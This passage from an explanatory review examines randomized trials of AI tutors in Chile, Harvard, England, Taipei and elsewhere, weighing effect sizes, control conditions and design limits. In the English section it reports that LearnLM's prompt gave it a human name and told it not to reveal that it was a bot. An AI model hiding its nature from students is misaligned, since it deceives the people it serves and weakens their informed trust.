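Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested emails about an AI assistant that every student in a compulsory econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile could already use. Econometrics is the branch of statistics that economists use to analyze data. Students have to pass the course to begin the master's stage of their degree.

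Gallegos built the assistant, GPT-UAI, on the ChatGPT platform using lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters. Students could open it for free through a link on the course website. The course's seven sections of 40 to 50 students shared a syllabus and exam materials. Gallegos randomly assigned individual students within each section, so differences between instructors could not explain the results, although they might in Maryland.

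The first intervention encouraged students to use the assistant. In the two days before the midterm exam, a third of the students got three emails that introduced GPT-UAI, suggested an example question and linked to a video less than a minute long. The control students got no emails, but about two thirds of them already knew about the assistant.

Before the final exam, Gallegos held a second lottery among the same students, and about half got three emails on how to use GPT-UAI. The first email had a prompt to paste into the chat, in which the student asked GPT-UAI to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer and ask three diagnostic questions. GPT-UAI was then supposed to guide the student through the problem step by step and end with a similar exercise to do alone. The second email had a prompt for five exam-style questions without solutions, with corrections after the student answered.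 The third email dealt with mistakes in GPT-UAI's answers. It had a prompt for a worked exercise, followed by a check of the assumptions and of whether the answer made sense.

The two interventions had these effects, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Encouragement, before the midterm | Guidance, before the final |
|---|---|---|
| Share of students who used GPT-UAI | +11 points (6), from 51% | +11 points (6), from 49% |
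| Average number of uses | +1.2 (0.5), from 1.8 | +1.2 (0.5), from 2.9 |
| Rated usefulness, from 0 to 10 | +0.5 (0.5), from 3.7 | +1.4 (0.5), from 3.9 |
| Exam grade, in SDs | +0.05 (0.12) | +0.22 (0.10) |

Both sets of emails increased use of the assistant by about the same amount, but only the guidance emails clearly improved students' opinion of it and their exam grades. Because 95 percent of the control group used some AI tool to study for the final, the trial does not compare studying with AI to studying without it.

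### Passing the exam

Guidance raised the share of students who passed the final from 65 percent to about 77 percent. The rise is 12 percentage points in the paper's abstract and 12.8 in its results table, with a 95 percent range from about 3 to 22.

The reported 12.8-point change is large for a modest improvement in grades. Chilean grades run from 1 to 7, and a student needs a 4 to pass. The control average was 4.26, so many students were close to the passing grade, and an increase of 0.21 was enough to move some of them from failing to passing. If grades followed a bell curve, an increase of that size would have done so for about 8 percent of students, so the reported change may be partly due to chance.

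Guidance raised business students' scores by 5 points on the open-response part of their exam, where one would expect step-by-step practice to help, but made no detectable difference on the multiple-choice part.

About a third of the control group said they had seen the guidance, half of them through classmates and half through emails they were not supposed to get. This probably made the measured effect too small. Gallegos estimates that seeing the guidance raised grades by 0.39 SD among students who saw it because of the second lottery.

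### How did the guidance work?

Gallegos concludes that learning depends less on whether students adopt an assistant than on how they use it. The encouragement emails support this, since they produced about as many extra sessions as guidance did, without a clear gain in learning. But the estimates are not precise enough to show that guidance worked better than encouragement. The range for encouragement, from a loss of 0.17 SD to a gain of 0.28 SD, includes the 0.22 SD gain from guidance. The two effects differ by about 0.17 SD, with a standard error of about 0.15 SD.

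The timing also differed. Students had more reason to study hard for the final, which largely determined whether they could continue their degrees. Encouragement emails might also have worked better then.

Gallegos did not track individual use of GPT-UAI, so the evidence about how students used it comes from surveys stapled to the exam papers. In the control group, 62 percent reported using it largely as a tutor, compared with about 72 percent of students who got guidance. However, only 49 percent of that group said they had used GPT-UAI at all. Some students must have been describing other chatbots or answering carelessly, so the roughly 10-point increase in tutor-style use is not very reliable.

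The emails could also have helped students who never opened GPT-UAI. They came from the course coordinators shortly before the exam, and the prompts named topics such as probit and logit models (two methods for analyzing yes-or-no outcomes). The topics were already on the syllabus, but students could have taken the list as a hint about what to study. Telling students to practice exam questions may also help even without a chatbot. Testing this would require a group that got the same topics and study advice with no mention of AI.

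In Chile too, the AI assistant may have displaced other course materials. Students who got guidance rated GPT-UAI more useful over the semester, and the course readings and lab sessions less useful, but their exam grades still rose. Spending less time on other materials therefore need not reduce learning if students replace them with good practice.

### Access without guidance

Together, the trials suggest that giving students an assistant helps little unless someone also shows them how to study with it. Most Maryland students had an assistant that answered questions directly, and their grades were no better. In Chile, prompts that made a similar assistant give practice questions and corrections probably helped.

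Two trials this different cannot prove this, however. The Maryland trial compared classes that had an assistant with classes that did not, while every student in the Chilean trial had one. The Maryland trial also provided guidance, with links to a guide for students and talking points for instructors. The trials differed in their subjects, their exams and the students' reasons to study as well. Uptake alone could explain much of the contrast. About half of the Chilean control group used GPT-UAI without receiving any emails, whereas 85 percent of the Maryland students never opened their assistant, so prompts could not have helped them use it better.

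Gallegos warns in J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* that the results may not carry over to other subjects or groups of students. Guidance does not always raise scores. In an experiment at UMass Amherst, an instructor let one of two sections use AI, with guidance on using it well, and both sections did about equally well on paper exams. The experiment had only one section in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

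A direct test would randomly assign students in the same course to have no course assistant, the assistant alone, or the assistant with guidance. Students in all three groups could still use ChatGPT, so the trial would measure what the university's assistant and guidance add to the AI that students already have.

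## Massachusetts, England and Taipei: gains in well-resourced settings

In Turkey, Tennessee and Maryland, students who already had trained teachers and good materials gained little or nothing from an AI tutor. Three other trials suggest that AI tutors can also help students in well-resourced settings. Harvard undergraduates learned more physics from one AI lesson than from a well-taught class. Secondary students in England did at least as well when a human tutor checked the AI's messages as when the tutor worked alone. High school students in Taipei did better on a programming exam when an algorithm set the difficulty of their practice problems.

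None of the three trials compared an unsupervised AI tutor with ordinary schooling over a term. The Harvard trial compared single lessons. In the English trial, a human tutor read every AI message before the student saw it. In the Taipei trial, both groups had the same AI tutor.

### Harvard: an AI lesson or a class

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran their trial in fall 2023 in Physical Sciences 2, a physics course for life sciences students that Kestin teaches. *Scientific Reports* published the results in 2025. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that 194 students took part, over two lessons a week apart.

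The control group received unusually good teaching. In Kestin's classes, students work on problems in groups while the instructor gives feedback, and get explanations after they have struggled a little. Deslauriers and colleagues found this kind of active learning more effective than lectures.

For the AI lesson, students stayed in their dorms and worked through the same activities with PS2 Pal, a chatbot Kestin had built on OpenAI's GPT models. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that he gave it the correct solutions and the feedback notes he had planned for class. He also instructed it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and to give away only one step per message. This guardrail was looser than GPT Tutor's in Turkey, which was never supposed to give a full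 solution. The team scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so uptake was not a problem.

The trial used a crossover, in which every student gets both conditions in turn. In the first week, one group went to class for the lesson on surface tension while the other stayed home with PS2 Pal. The next week they swapped for the lesson on fluid flow. To see why this helps, suppose the AI lesson is really worth one extra point on the test. Suppose also that Group 1 happens to be half a point stronger than Group 2, and that the second week's test is one point easier. The average scores might be:

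| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Class: 3.5 | AI: 5.5 |
| Group 2 | AI: 4.0 | Class: 4.0 |

The first week alone would put the AI's advantage at 0.5 points, and the second week alone at 1.5. Over both weeks, students average 4.75 after AI lessons and 3.75 after classes, which gives the correct difference of one point. Both averages include the stronger group once and the easier test once, so those effects cancel out. A crossover can therefore give a fairly precise result with fewer than 200 students.

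The Gazette reports that the average score after the lesson was 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 in class. Liang's blog post about the preprint, *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, gives medians of 4.5 and 3.5 on a six-point scale. Headlines usually say that students learned twice as much with the tutor. If so, the averages imply that students started at about 2.8 and gained around 1.6 points with the AI tutor and 0.8 in class. The difference of 0.8 points is more useful than the ratio, because a small gain in the control group makes any ratio look large.

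### What two lessons can show

Students took the final test as soon as each lesson ended, so the trial measured only immediate learning. Some of that learning would have faded by the end of the semester, perhaps more after one kind of lesson than the other. Students might have remembered more a month later from group work that felt slow and confusing, as research on desirable difficulties would suggest, or the AI lesson's advantage might have lasted. The team could have checked with a later quiz on surface tension, since only one group had learned that topic from the chatbot. But the course's final exam could not show the effect of AI tutoring in general, because by then every student had taken one lesson of each kind.

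Two lessons are also too few to show whether students would keep working with PS2 Pal once it was no longer new, or without someone watching over Zoom. KQED raises this doubt even about highly motivated Harvard students.

Students in the AI lesson also worked alone and at their own pace, unlike those in the class. The researchers think self-pacing and personal feedback explain the gain. Miller told the Gazette that well-prepared students sometimes get bored in class while others struggle to keep up. A booklet with the same problems, Kestin's notes and the worked solutions would also let students set their own pace. The trial didn't include a group that used one, so nobody knows how much the conversation with the AI added.

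Kestin wants to use the tutor to introduce topics before class, when it needs to know little about the individual student, and to keep class time for harder work. That fits the difference between his result and the one in Turkey. PS2 Pal taught students new material, whereas GPT Tutor helped them practice what a teacher had just explained and so had less left to teach.

*StudentBench* (2026), a much newer experiment, has the same two gaps. It compared AI tutors with human tutors for paid adults preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains. But it tested people immediately afterward and had no group that worked through practice problems without a tutor. The equivalent gains could mean that both kinds of tutor taught well, or that most of the learning came from the practice.

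### England: AI drafts with a human in charge

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics website that many British schools use in lessons, describe a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. The students had an hour a week on Eedi's well-developed website, and the trial added qualified teachers who were on call to tutor them by chat. The schools themselves were not especially privileged, and their scores on the government's measure of student progress ranged from the 5th to the 75th percentile.

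Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the site offered help and then asked the same question again. The team assigned 91 students to get hints that Eedi's staff had written in advance for each wrong answer, and the other 74 to chat with a tutor.

At the start of each chat, a second random assignment determined whether a human tutor wrote all the messages or LearnLM drafted them. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with further training for teaching. The tutor approved, edited or replaced each of its drafts, and was told to revise a draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves. The same student could get a human tutor for one mistake and LearnLM for the next.

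LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it and an instruction not to give the answer. It also contained a human name for LearnLM to use and an instruction not to reveal that it was a bot. Students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not they did. Students might have behaved differently with a tutor they knew was a machine.

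### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4 percent of them unchanged, or 76.4 percent counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. A later review found no harmful messages and five factual errors, including one in which LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2.

The error rate was low partly because the prompt contained so much information. The team notes that subjects with answers open to interpretation, such as history, would not offer the same support.

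The 76.4 percent is a share of messages, and a student experiences a whole conversation. A typical session had about eight turns. If LearnLM drafted four of them and edits fell at random, the chance that a conversation went by without a substantial edit would be

0.764⁴ ≈ 0.34

Edits were probably concentrated in difficult conversations, which would raise that figure, but human tutors still shaped a large share of the sessions. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* therefore goes too far in suggesting that the trial shows AI can work as a teaching tool "on its own."

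The reasons for the edits show what LearnLM might have done without supervision. Tutors made 44.3 percent of the edits to adjust pacing. Typically, a student had found the answer and LearnLM's message asked why it was right, so the tutor let the student go. Another 33.6 percent of edits made a message clearer or more accurate in context, and 19.5 percent changed its tone. All five tutors interviewed after the trial said LearnLM's persistence could frustrate students. In Tennessee, where no human softened Khanmigo's questions, most students rarely wrote to it.

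Some of these edits may not have helped students learn. A student who has just picked the right option may have guessed, and a question about the reasoning would reveal that. To test the edits, the team would have needed a group that received LearnLM's messages unedited, which it ruled out for safety.

### Corrected mistakes and the next topic

The team adjusted the results for how well students had done before the trial:

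| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question on the topic correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row comes close to measuring assisted performance, because students had just discussed the same question with a tutor. One of the sample messages in LearnLM's prompt even sends the student back to select the answer. A student who ruled out the first wrong option and guessed would also be right a third of the time. The 93.0 percent shows that the chats solved the immediate problem, but it is weak evidence of what students learned.

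The third row is the best evidence of learning, because students faced a new question without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 12.4. The abstract gives the 5.5 points without the range. The team estimates a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better, which is encouraging but falls short of the usual standard for a firm result. It is safer to conclude that reviewed AI messages were about as good as an experienced tutor's own, and possibly better.

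The comparison also covers only students who started the next topic on the same day. Judging by the published counts, about 75 percent of sessions with human tutors and 70 percent of sessions with LearnLM led to a same-day start. If LearnLM's longer chats left slower students without time for the next topic, those who reached it would be a slightly stronger group, and the comparison would overstate LearnLM's advantage. The difference between the two percentages is small enough that it could be due to chance.

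The comparison between tutoring and hints has a different problem. Students who canceled a chat before it began got a hint instead, and the team counted them in the hint group. This moved some impatient students out of the tutoring group, so the comparison is no longer fully random. That is very unlikely to explain the gap of about 26 points in corrected mistakes, but it could matter for results on the next topic, where students with human tutors did only 4.6 points better than those given hints, with an uncertainty range that also includes zero.

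Each student in the tutoring group got both kinds of chat, so the trial has the same limit as Harvard's crossover. It can compare one chat with another, but not a term of AI tutoring with a term of human tutoring. Tutors also said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these in their own chats, the trial's estimate of LearnLM's advantage would be too low.

### Does human review save money?

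After the trial, the team ran a small simulation in which six tutors handled chats with six colleagues who played students. When tutors reviewed LearnLM's drafts, each chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, but they could manage 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3. That works out to about 41 chats an hour instead of 35, and the estimated cost per chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86.

A saving of 14 percent would not bring tutoring to many more students. Nearly all of the remaining cost was the tutor's pay, since the model cost less than half a penny per chat. Removing the human reviewer would save much more, but the trial provides no evidence about how that would affect learning.

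Having tutors review AI suggestions may help students more when the tutors are weaker. Stanford SCALE also describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers a human tutor three suggested replies to choose from or edit. The trial covered 1,000 American elementary school students in spring 2024. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than those whose tutors worked alone, and the gain reached 9 points among students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Eedi's tutors were all qualified teachers, so they probably had less to gain from good suggestions.

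*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports on 39 teachers' trials of an AI tutoring platform over four weeks of GCSE science, the course that leads to exams at age 16. Of the students who took the first test, 30.7 percent missed the last one. The tests were also written for the trials, and four weeks is again too short to measure lasting learning.

### Taipei: the same tutor, different problems

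Most work on LLM tutors tries to improve the conversation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies, of which only 20 explicitly estimated what the student knew. Just nine of those also included a teaching strategy, an action that depended on the estimate, and a measured outcome for the student. The Taipei trial tested using such an estimate to decide what the student should practice next.

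For *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues worked with Taipei's city government to offer a five-month online Python course in ten high schools in 2025. The team included Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who had led the Turkish trial. Students volunteered for the course, and those who passed earned a certificate they could use in college applications.

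All students watched the same recorded lectures and used the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was given the solution to each problem but instructed not to reveal it. Each of the ten modules had a bank of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty, and homework usually required 15 of them. Students could submit as many solutions as they liked but had to solve each problem before moving on. The team randomly assigned individual students to two groups. The control group worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm set the difficulty of each new problem for the other group.

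### How the algorithm chose

The team judged students by how many serious attempts they needed to solve a problem. A language model read the successive versions of a student's code and counted only those that changed the logic, so fixing a typo did not count. Older software often judges students by whether each answer is right or wrong, which would not have worked here because everyone eventually got every problem right and almost nobody did so on the first try.

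The algorithm uses a simple model of learning. At the start of a module, a student needs many attempts to solve a problem. With practice the number falls toward a floor, the student's level once they have mastered the material. Each problem closes part of the gap, and harder problems close more of it:

gap after a problem = gap before × exp(−s × (1.2 + d))

Here s is the student's learning speed, and d is the problem's difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. With s = 0.3, about 70 percent of the gap remains after an easy problem and about 38 percent after a hard one (d = 2).

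The team then set a target difficulty for each stage. Students should get easy problems until 60 percent of the gap remains, then medium ones until 40 percent, hard ones until 20 percent, and very hard ones after that. For two invented students whose learning speeds the algorithm already knows, these rules give:

| | Faster learner (s = 0.3) | Slower learner (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Problems 1–2 | Problems 1–5 |
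| Medium | Problem 3 | Problems 6–7 |
| Hard | Problem 4 | Problems 8–9 |
| Very hard | From problem 5 | From problem 10 |

Nobody knows a student's speed in advance, so the algorithm has to infer it. It keeps a list of possible profiles based on earlier students. Each profile has a starting level, a floor and a speed, and the algorithm gives it a probability. After every problem, the algorithm raises the probability of profiles that predicted the observed number of attempts and lowers the others. Suppose both invented students start at six attempts on the model's scale and have a floor of two. After two easy problems, the model would expect the faster learner to need about 5.4 attempts on a medium problem and the slower one about 8.1. A real student who needed only four would fit the faster profile about three times as well as the slower one.

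To pick the next problem, the algorithm simulates the next ten problems 50 times for each of the four difficulties. It chooses the difficulty that keeps the student closest to the target on average, and repeats the calculation after each problem.

Conversations with the chatbot mattered less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. A language model rated how productively students used the chatbot, and this rating fed into the first guess about a student's speed in each module. When the team removed all measures produced by a language model from that first guess in simulations, the algorithm's average score fell only from 0.942 to 0.935, where 1 means a perfect match to the target difficulty.

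### A gain of 0.15 SD, and who it leaves out

At the end of the course, students took a two-hour exam on paper, without devices, and outside graders marked it. The exam measures unassisted performance much better than the tests in the other two trials, because it covered months of work. The control group averaged about 32 marks out of 100, and the personalized group scored 3.5 marks higher after adjustment, an intent-to-treat effect of 0.15 SD, with a 95 percent range from about 0.02 to 0.28.

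The main analysis includes 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The team had planned to exclude students who missed the exam (94) or were flagged for cheating (29), but it had not planned to exclude another 154 who were in their final year. These students took a faster version of the course, and because of delays, the algorithm only started working about halfway through it. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether the algorithm works when it is switched on. With them included, the effect falls to about 0.11 SD and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The lower figure is also relevant to a city deciding whether to buy such a system, since delays are part of running software in schools.

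The team also randomly assigned students to one of three versions of the chatbot's prompt. One version encouraged discovery, one emphasized repeated practice with feedback, and one had the chatbot act as a study partner. Exam scores did not differ significantly between the versions, though modest differences remain possible.

### Better matched, or just harder?

Students in the personalized group finished about as many problems as the control group but spent much longer on them. According to The Hechinger Report, they practiced for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the control group. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours. Chung and colleagues write that the gain came without more instruction time, which is true only of the lectures.

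All students could practice as long as they wanted, whereas in Nigeria and Ghana the organizers scheduled extra time for one group. The order of the problems led one group to practice longer, so the extra time was part of the algorithm's effect. The team attributes nearly all of the gain to this extra time, although students who practice longer may also differ in other ways that raise scores.

The team says these students practiced longer because well-matched problems kept them engaged. A simpler possible explanation is that their problems were harder and took more time. In the simulations, the algorithm's problems had an average difficulty of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.8 for a typical fixed sequence. The averages for fast and slow learners were almost the same, at 2.76 and 2.68. If the real trial was similar, the control group spent most of its time on easy problems, and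 much of the gain could have come from moving everyone to harder problems sooner.

Chung and colleagues reject this explanation because harder problems had no statistically significant effect on exam scores in an earlier pilot that set difficulty at random. But that analysis included only 28 students and estimated a gain of 0.42 SD for each step up in difficulty, with a standard error of 0.36. This estimate is too uncertain to rule out a benefit large enough to explain the whole effect in Taipei. In the pilot, harder problems seemed to help mainly students who already knew some Python, whereas beginners gained most in the main trial. This difference is some evidence for matching.

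A third group given a fixed sequence that reached hard problems sooner would have tested this directly. If that group had done as well as the personalized one, schools could get the benefit by reordering their worksheets.

The trial also had no group without the chatbot, so the 0.15 SD result can't be used to judge whether the chatbot itself helped. Chung told Knowledge at Wharton that students often don't know what to ask, which limits any tutor that waits for questions. Choosing the next problem for students avoids this limit, because they have to do the homework whether or not they write to the chatbot.

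## What students without the tutor had instead

A tutor's measured effect is what students learned with it minus what similar students learned in the control condition, so the same tutor has a smaller measured effect when the control condition is better. The effect was 0.15 SD in Taipei, where control students had the same lectures and chatbot as everyone else, and 0.31 SD in Benin City, where they had no after-school sessions. This difference alone does not show that the Nigerian tutor was twice as good.

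Suppose a tutor always brings students to an average of 53 on the toy test, where the SD is 10. Three schools try it, and they differ only in what the control students do during the same hours:

| Control students' activity | Control average | Tutor average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | 50 | 53 | +0.3 SD |
| Practice from a textbook with a teacher in the room | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Work with a good human tutor in groups of three | 55 | 53 | −0.2 SD |

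Researchers would report a large gain at one school, no effect at another and harm at a third, even though the tutor taught every student equally well.

The English trial compared LearnLM with both written hints and human tutors. LearnLM looked far better than written hints at getting students to correct a mistake, but barely better than a human tutor.

The right comparison depends on the decision. De Simone and colleagues made the comparison that a Nigerian official needs when deciding whether to open the computer labs after school or leave them locked. An official who has already decided to run the sessions, and is choosing between Copilot and workbooks, needs a comparison of those two, which the trial did not include.

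### Ten control conditions

The World Bank sorts economies into four income groups each July, using national income per person. Turkey is upper-middle-income, not high-income, and so is China, according to Venditti (2026), in *Mapped*. The main trials compare as follows:

| Trial | Income group | What control students had | Extra study time with the tutor | Adult present during tutor use | Control students' access to chatbots |
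|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Low | Ordinary mathematics lessons | None planned, probably some | Yes | Not allowed in lessons |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | Ordinary lessons, nothing after school | About 13 hours | Yes | Some got into the sessions |
| Ghana | Lower-middle | Ordinary lessons and extracurricular activities | Up to an hour a week | Yes | Unknown |
| Turkey | Upper-middle | Practice with textbook and notes | None | Yes | None during practice |
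| Tennessee | High | Other remedial mathematics, often on a computer | None | Yes | None in the practice programs |
| Maryland | High | Similar courses without the assistant | None scheduled | No | Yes, public chatbots |
| Chile | High | The same course and assistant, without the emails | None scheduled | No | Yes, and 95% used AI |
| Harvard | High | A well-taught class with group work | None | Yes, over Zoom | Unknown |
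| England | High | Written hints or a human tutor | None scheduled | Yes, a tutor online | None on the website |
| Taipei | High | The same course and chatbot, with problems in a fixed order | At least 5 hours, by choice | Not for homework | Yes, the same chatbot |

Control students in the Taipei and Chilean trials could use the same AI assistant as the treatment group, so the results don't belong in a ranking of AI tutors. Chung and colleagues tested the effect of how problems were chosen, and Gallegos tested the effect of emails.

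Control students' access to other chatbots will probably matter more in future trials. The Turkish control group had only books in 2023, whereas Maryland's control students could open ChatGPT in 2025. A trial like Maryland's compares two chatbots, one of which students already know, so even an excellent assistant might show little benefit. Similarly, if control students in Nigeria come to study English with a chatbot on their own phones, an exact repeat of the 2024 program could produce a smaller effect even though the program is just as good.

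### The case for scarcity

Many of the largest reported gains come from places where students have few people to ask for help. If a school has too few teachers, or a teacher is unsure of the material, a tutor adds a lot because students had little help to begin with. De Simone and colleagues describe a teacher shortage that is particularly severe in sub-Saharan Africa, made worse by high turnover and the specialized knowledge that secondary teaching requires. *Teaching with Gemini* reports that qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, and that fewer than two thirds of students finish junior secondary school.

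A chatbot could also help students by teaching their teachers. In the Sierra Leone focus groups, teachers said Gemini had given them new ways to teach fractions, ratios and place value and improved their own knowledge of mathematics. A Harvard physics instructor has much less to gain this way.

The trial results broadly fit the idea that AI tutors help more where teachers are scarce. Effects were 0.26 to 0.36 SD in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana and below 0.1 SD in Tennessee. GPT Tutor in Turkey made no detectable difference. But students in Nigeria and Ghana also got extra hours of study, which could have produced larger effects there even if teachers were plentiful.

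Sierra Leone and Tennessee make a fairer pair. Both trials taught mathematics to students of similar ages, with a teacher in the room and little or no planned difference in study time. The effects were 0.258 SD in Sierra Leone and 0.084 SD in the second year in Tennessee, a gap of 0.174. The standard error of the gap combines the standard errors of the two estimates:

√(0.115² + 0.041²) ≈ 0.12

The 95 percent range for the gap therefore runs from about −0.07 to 0.41 SD. Even this relatively fair comparison between a poor setting and a rich one can't rule out that the two programs had the same effect.

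If the results did differ, how much students used the tutor could explain the gap as well as a scarcity of other help could. Oreopoulos and Low found that Tennessee students seldom wrote to Khanmigo.

Comparisons within single countries give mixed evidence on whether AI tutors help more where other help is scarce. Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors, fit that pattern, helping most where the tutors were weaker. In Turkey, however, students' losses did not clearly depend on whether they had a private tutor.

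### Who gained within each trial

In Sierra Leone, students who started further ahead in mathematics gained more from the Gemini lessons, although one might expect the students furthest behind to gain most if AI tutors work by filling gaps. For each SD that a student started ahead, the effect of the lessons was 0.195 SD larger, with a 95 percent range from 0.074 to 0.315. That implies a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below.

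The gain also came entirely from grade 8, with none in grade 7. Both results may have the same explanation, because grade 8 students had presumably learned more mathematics before the trial. The team tested starting scores and grade separately, so its analysis can't show which mattered.

Google's team had hoped to help weaker students most. It suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading limited their gains, although the weakest readers gained about as much as the rest. Girls and boys also had similar gains, as did students who were older than expected for their grade.

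Stronger students gained more in Nigeria too, although students at every level gained something. Students from better-off families also gained more than poorer students. De Simone and colleagues heard that many of the poorer students were using a computer for almost the first time, so they may have lost part of the six-week program.

Nigerian girls gained 0.42 SD more than boys. De Simone and colleagues advise caution about this figure because a girls-only school that had scored below the others before the program appears to have influenced it. The extra gain may therefore reflect that school more than girls in general.

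Beginners gained most in Taipei. The algorithm chose their problems, so they could benefit without knowing what to ask the chatbot. That might explain the difference from the Gemini and Copilot courses, where stronger students did better, but this is only a guess because the courses differed in so many other ways.

At Maryland, Liu and colleagues estimated that first-generation students, whose parents had not completed college, lost more than twice as much in final grades as other students. They found few other clear differences in the assistant's effects. Students with weaker high school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant, and Hispanic students used it more than white students.

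The result for first-generation students is worrying, but like the overall drop in grades, it could have arisen because the group with the assistant had stricter graders. Strict grading usually lowers the marks of less-prepared students the most. If first-generation students were less prepared on average, their grades could have dropped more even if the assistant had no effect.

### Students and countries can show opposite patterns

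AI tutors may still help more in countries where other help is scarce, even though the students who most needed help in Sierra Leone and Nigeria gained least. Those results describe differences between students, and differences between countries need not follow the same pattern.

Students in the same trial usually share a school and a control condition, so differences between them depend largely on who can make good use of the tutor. Between countries, the control condition itself changes. In this invented example, a weaker and a stronger student in each of two countries use the same tutor, and the numbers are the points each student learns in a term:

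| | With the tutor | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few teachers, weaker student | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Few teachers, stronger student | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Many teachers, weaker student | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Many teachers, stronger student | 9 | 7 | +2 |

Stronger students gain more from the tutor in both countries, but the average effect is 4.5 points in the country with few teachers and 1 point in the country with many. A researcher who looked only at differences between students would wrongly predict larger effects in the country with better schools.

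A scarcity of other help can explain why results differ between countries, even if weaker students gain least within each country. The Nigerian trial may contain both patterns, if students at a low-scoring school gained a lot while stronger students generally gained more than weaker ones.

The subgroup results count against the hope that an AI tutor will automatically give the most help to the students who have the least. A program like the one in Port Loko could narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries while widening the gap between students in the same classroom.

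### Tutoring by phone, without AI

Running the same program in several countries is a better way to study scarcity. Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues (2026) did this with human tutors during the COVID-19 school closures, in *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries*. Youth Impact had already tried the program in Botswana, where it is based. The new trials covered primary school children in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda.

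Each week for about eight weeks, an instructor phoned the child for 20 minutes of basic arithmetic. The instructor often checked what the child could do and chose problems at that level. Families also got text messages with exercises and encouragement. In every country except India, another group got only the texts.

On average, the calls and texts together raised scores by 0.32 SD, while texts alone raised them by 0.08 SD. The combined program cost about $11 per child and its eight calls took less than three hours in total, compared with $48 per student and about 13 hours of sessions in Nigeria. The two results are not directly comparable, because the phone trials measured only basic arithmetic and most of the children were out of school for long periods. But they show that people with ordinary phones can produce a gain as large as Copilot's without AI.

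The effects varied widely between countries. Angrist and colleagues scored children from 0 to 4, with a point for each operation they had reached, from addition to division. The calls raised this score by 1.19 points in Uganda and 0.56 in the Philippines. In Nepal, the gain was 0.21 points when government teachers made the calls and a statistically insignificant 0.13 when staff from nongovernmental organizations did.

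Uganda and the Philippines had kept children out of school for almost two years, so the control group had very little teaching. Among Ugandan fourth graders in the control group, the share who could divide fell from about 17 percent to 10 percent during the study. Among those who got the calls, the share was 48 percent at the end. Texts alone had a detectable effect only in those two countries. This is the clearest evidence in any of these trials that scarcity matters, since even a weak program helped where children had almost nothing else.

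The countries differed in how well the program was run, as well as in their control conditions. The trials in Uganda and the Philippines started last, by which time the organizers had improved. Instructors matched the lesson to the child's level 51 percent of the time in Nepal and 82 percent of the time in the later Ugandan trial. Angrist and colleagues think both the lack of schooling and the better matching contributed to the difference in results, but with only five countries they can't say how much each did.

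Differences between children gave less support to the scarcity explanation. Weaker and stronger children gained about equally, as one would hope when instructors adjust to each child. The children with the least educated caregivers gained the least, although Angrist and colleagues suggest that the program worked best for children whose caregivers had little education. They estimate gains of 0.56 points for children with a caregiver who had reached primary school, 0.40 for those with one who had reached secondary school, and 0.29 for the remaining children, whose caregivers presumably had even less schooling. The differences between these estimates are uncertain.

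A similar program had no detectable effect on mathematics or reading in Sierra Leone, although students there had few alternatives, which should have made it easy to help them. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,399 primary school children while schools were closed in 2020. Rising Academies, which later launched Rori in Ghana, arranged weekly calls of about 15 minutes in mathematics and in reading.

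The instructors in Sierra Leone followed a script that reviewed the latest lesson on educational radio, instead of choosing problems at the child's level. A third of the children who were supposed to get calls never listened to the radio lessons. Teachers also made only about half of the planned calls. Private school teachers made 59 percent of theirs, compared with 41 percent for government teachers, but their students learned no more. Crawfurd and colleagues take this as a sign that the program's design was more at fault than its delivery. Children who get little teaching have room for a large gain, but a program won't produce one unless it teaches them what they need.

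### Personalized software in rural China

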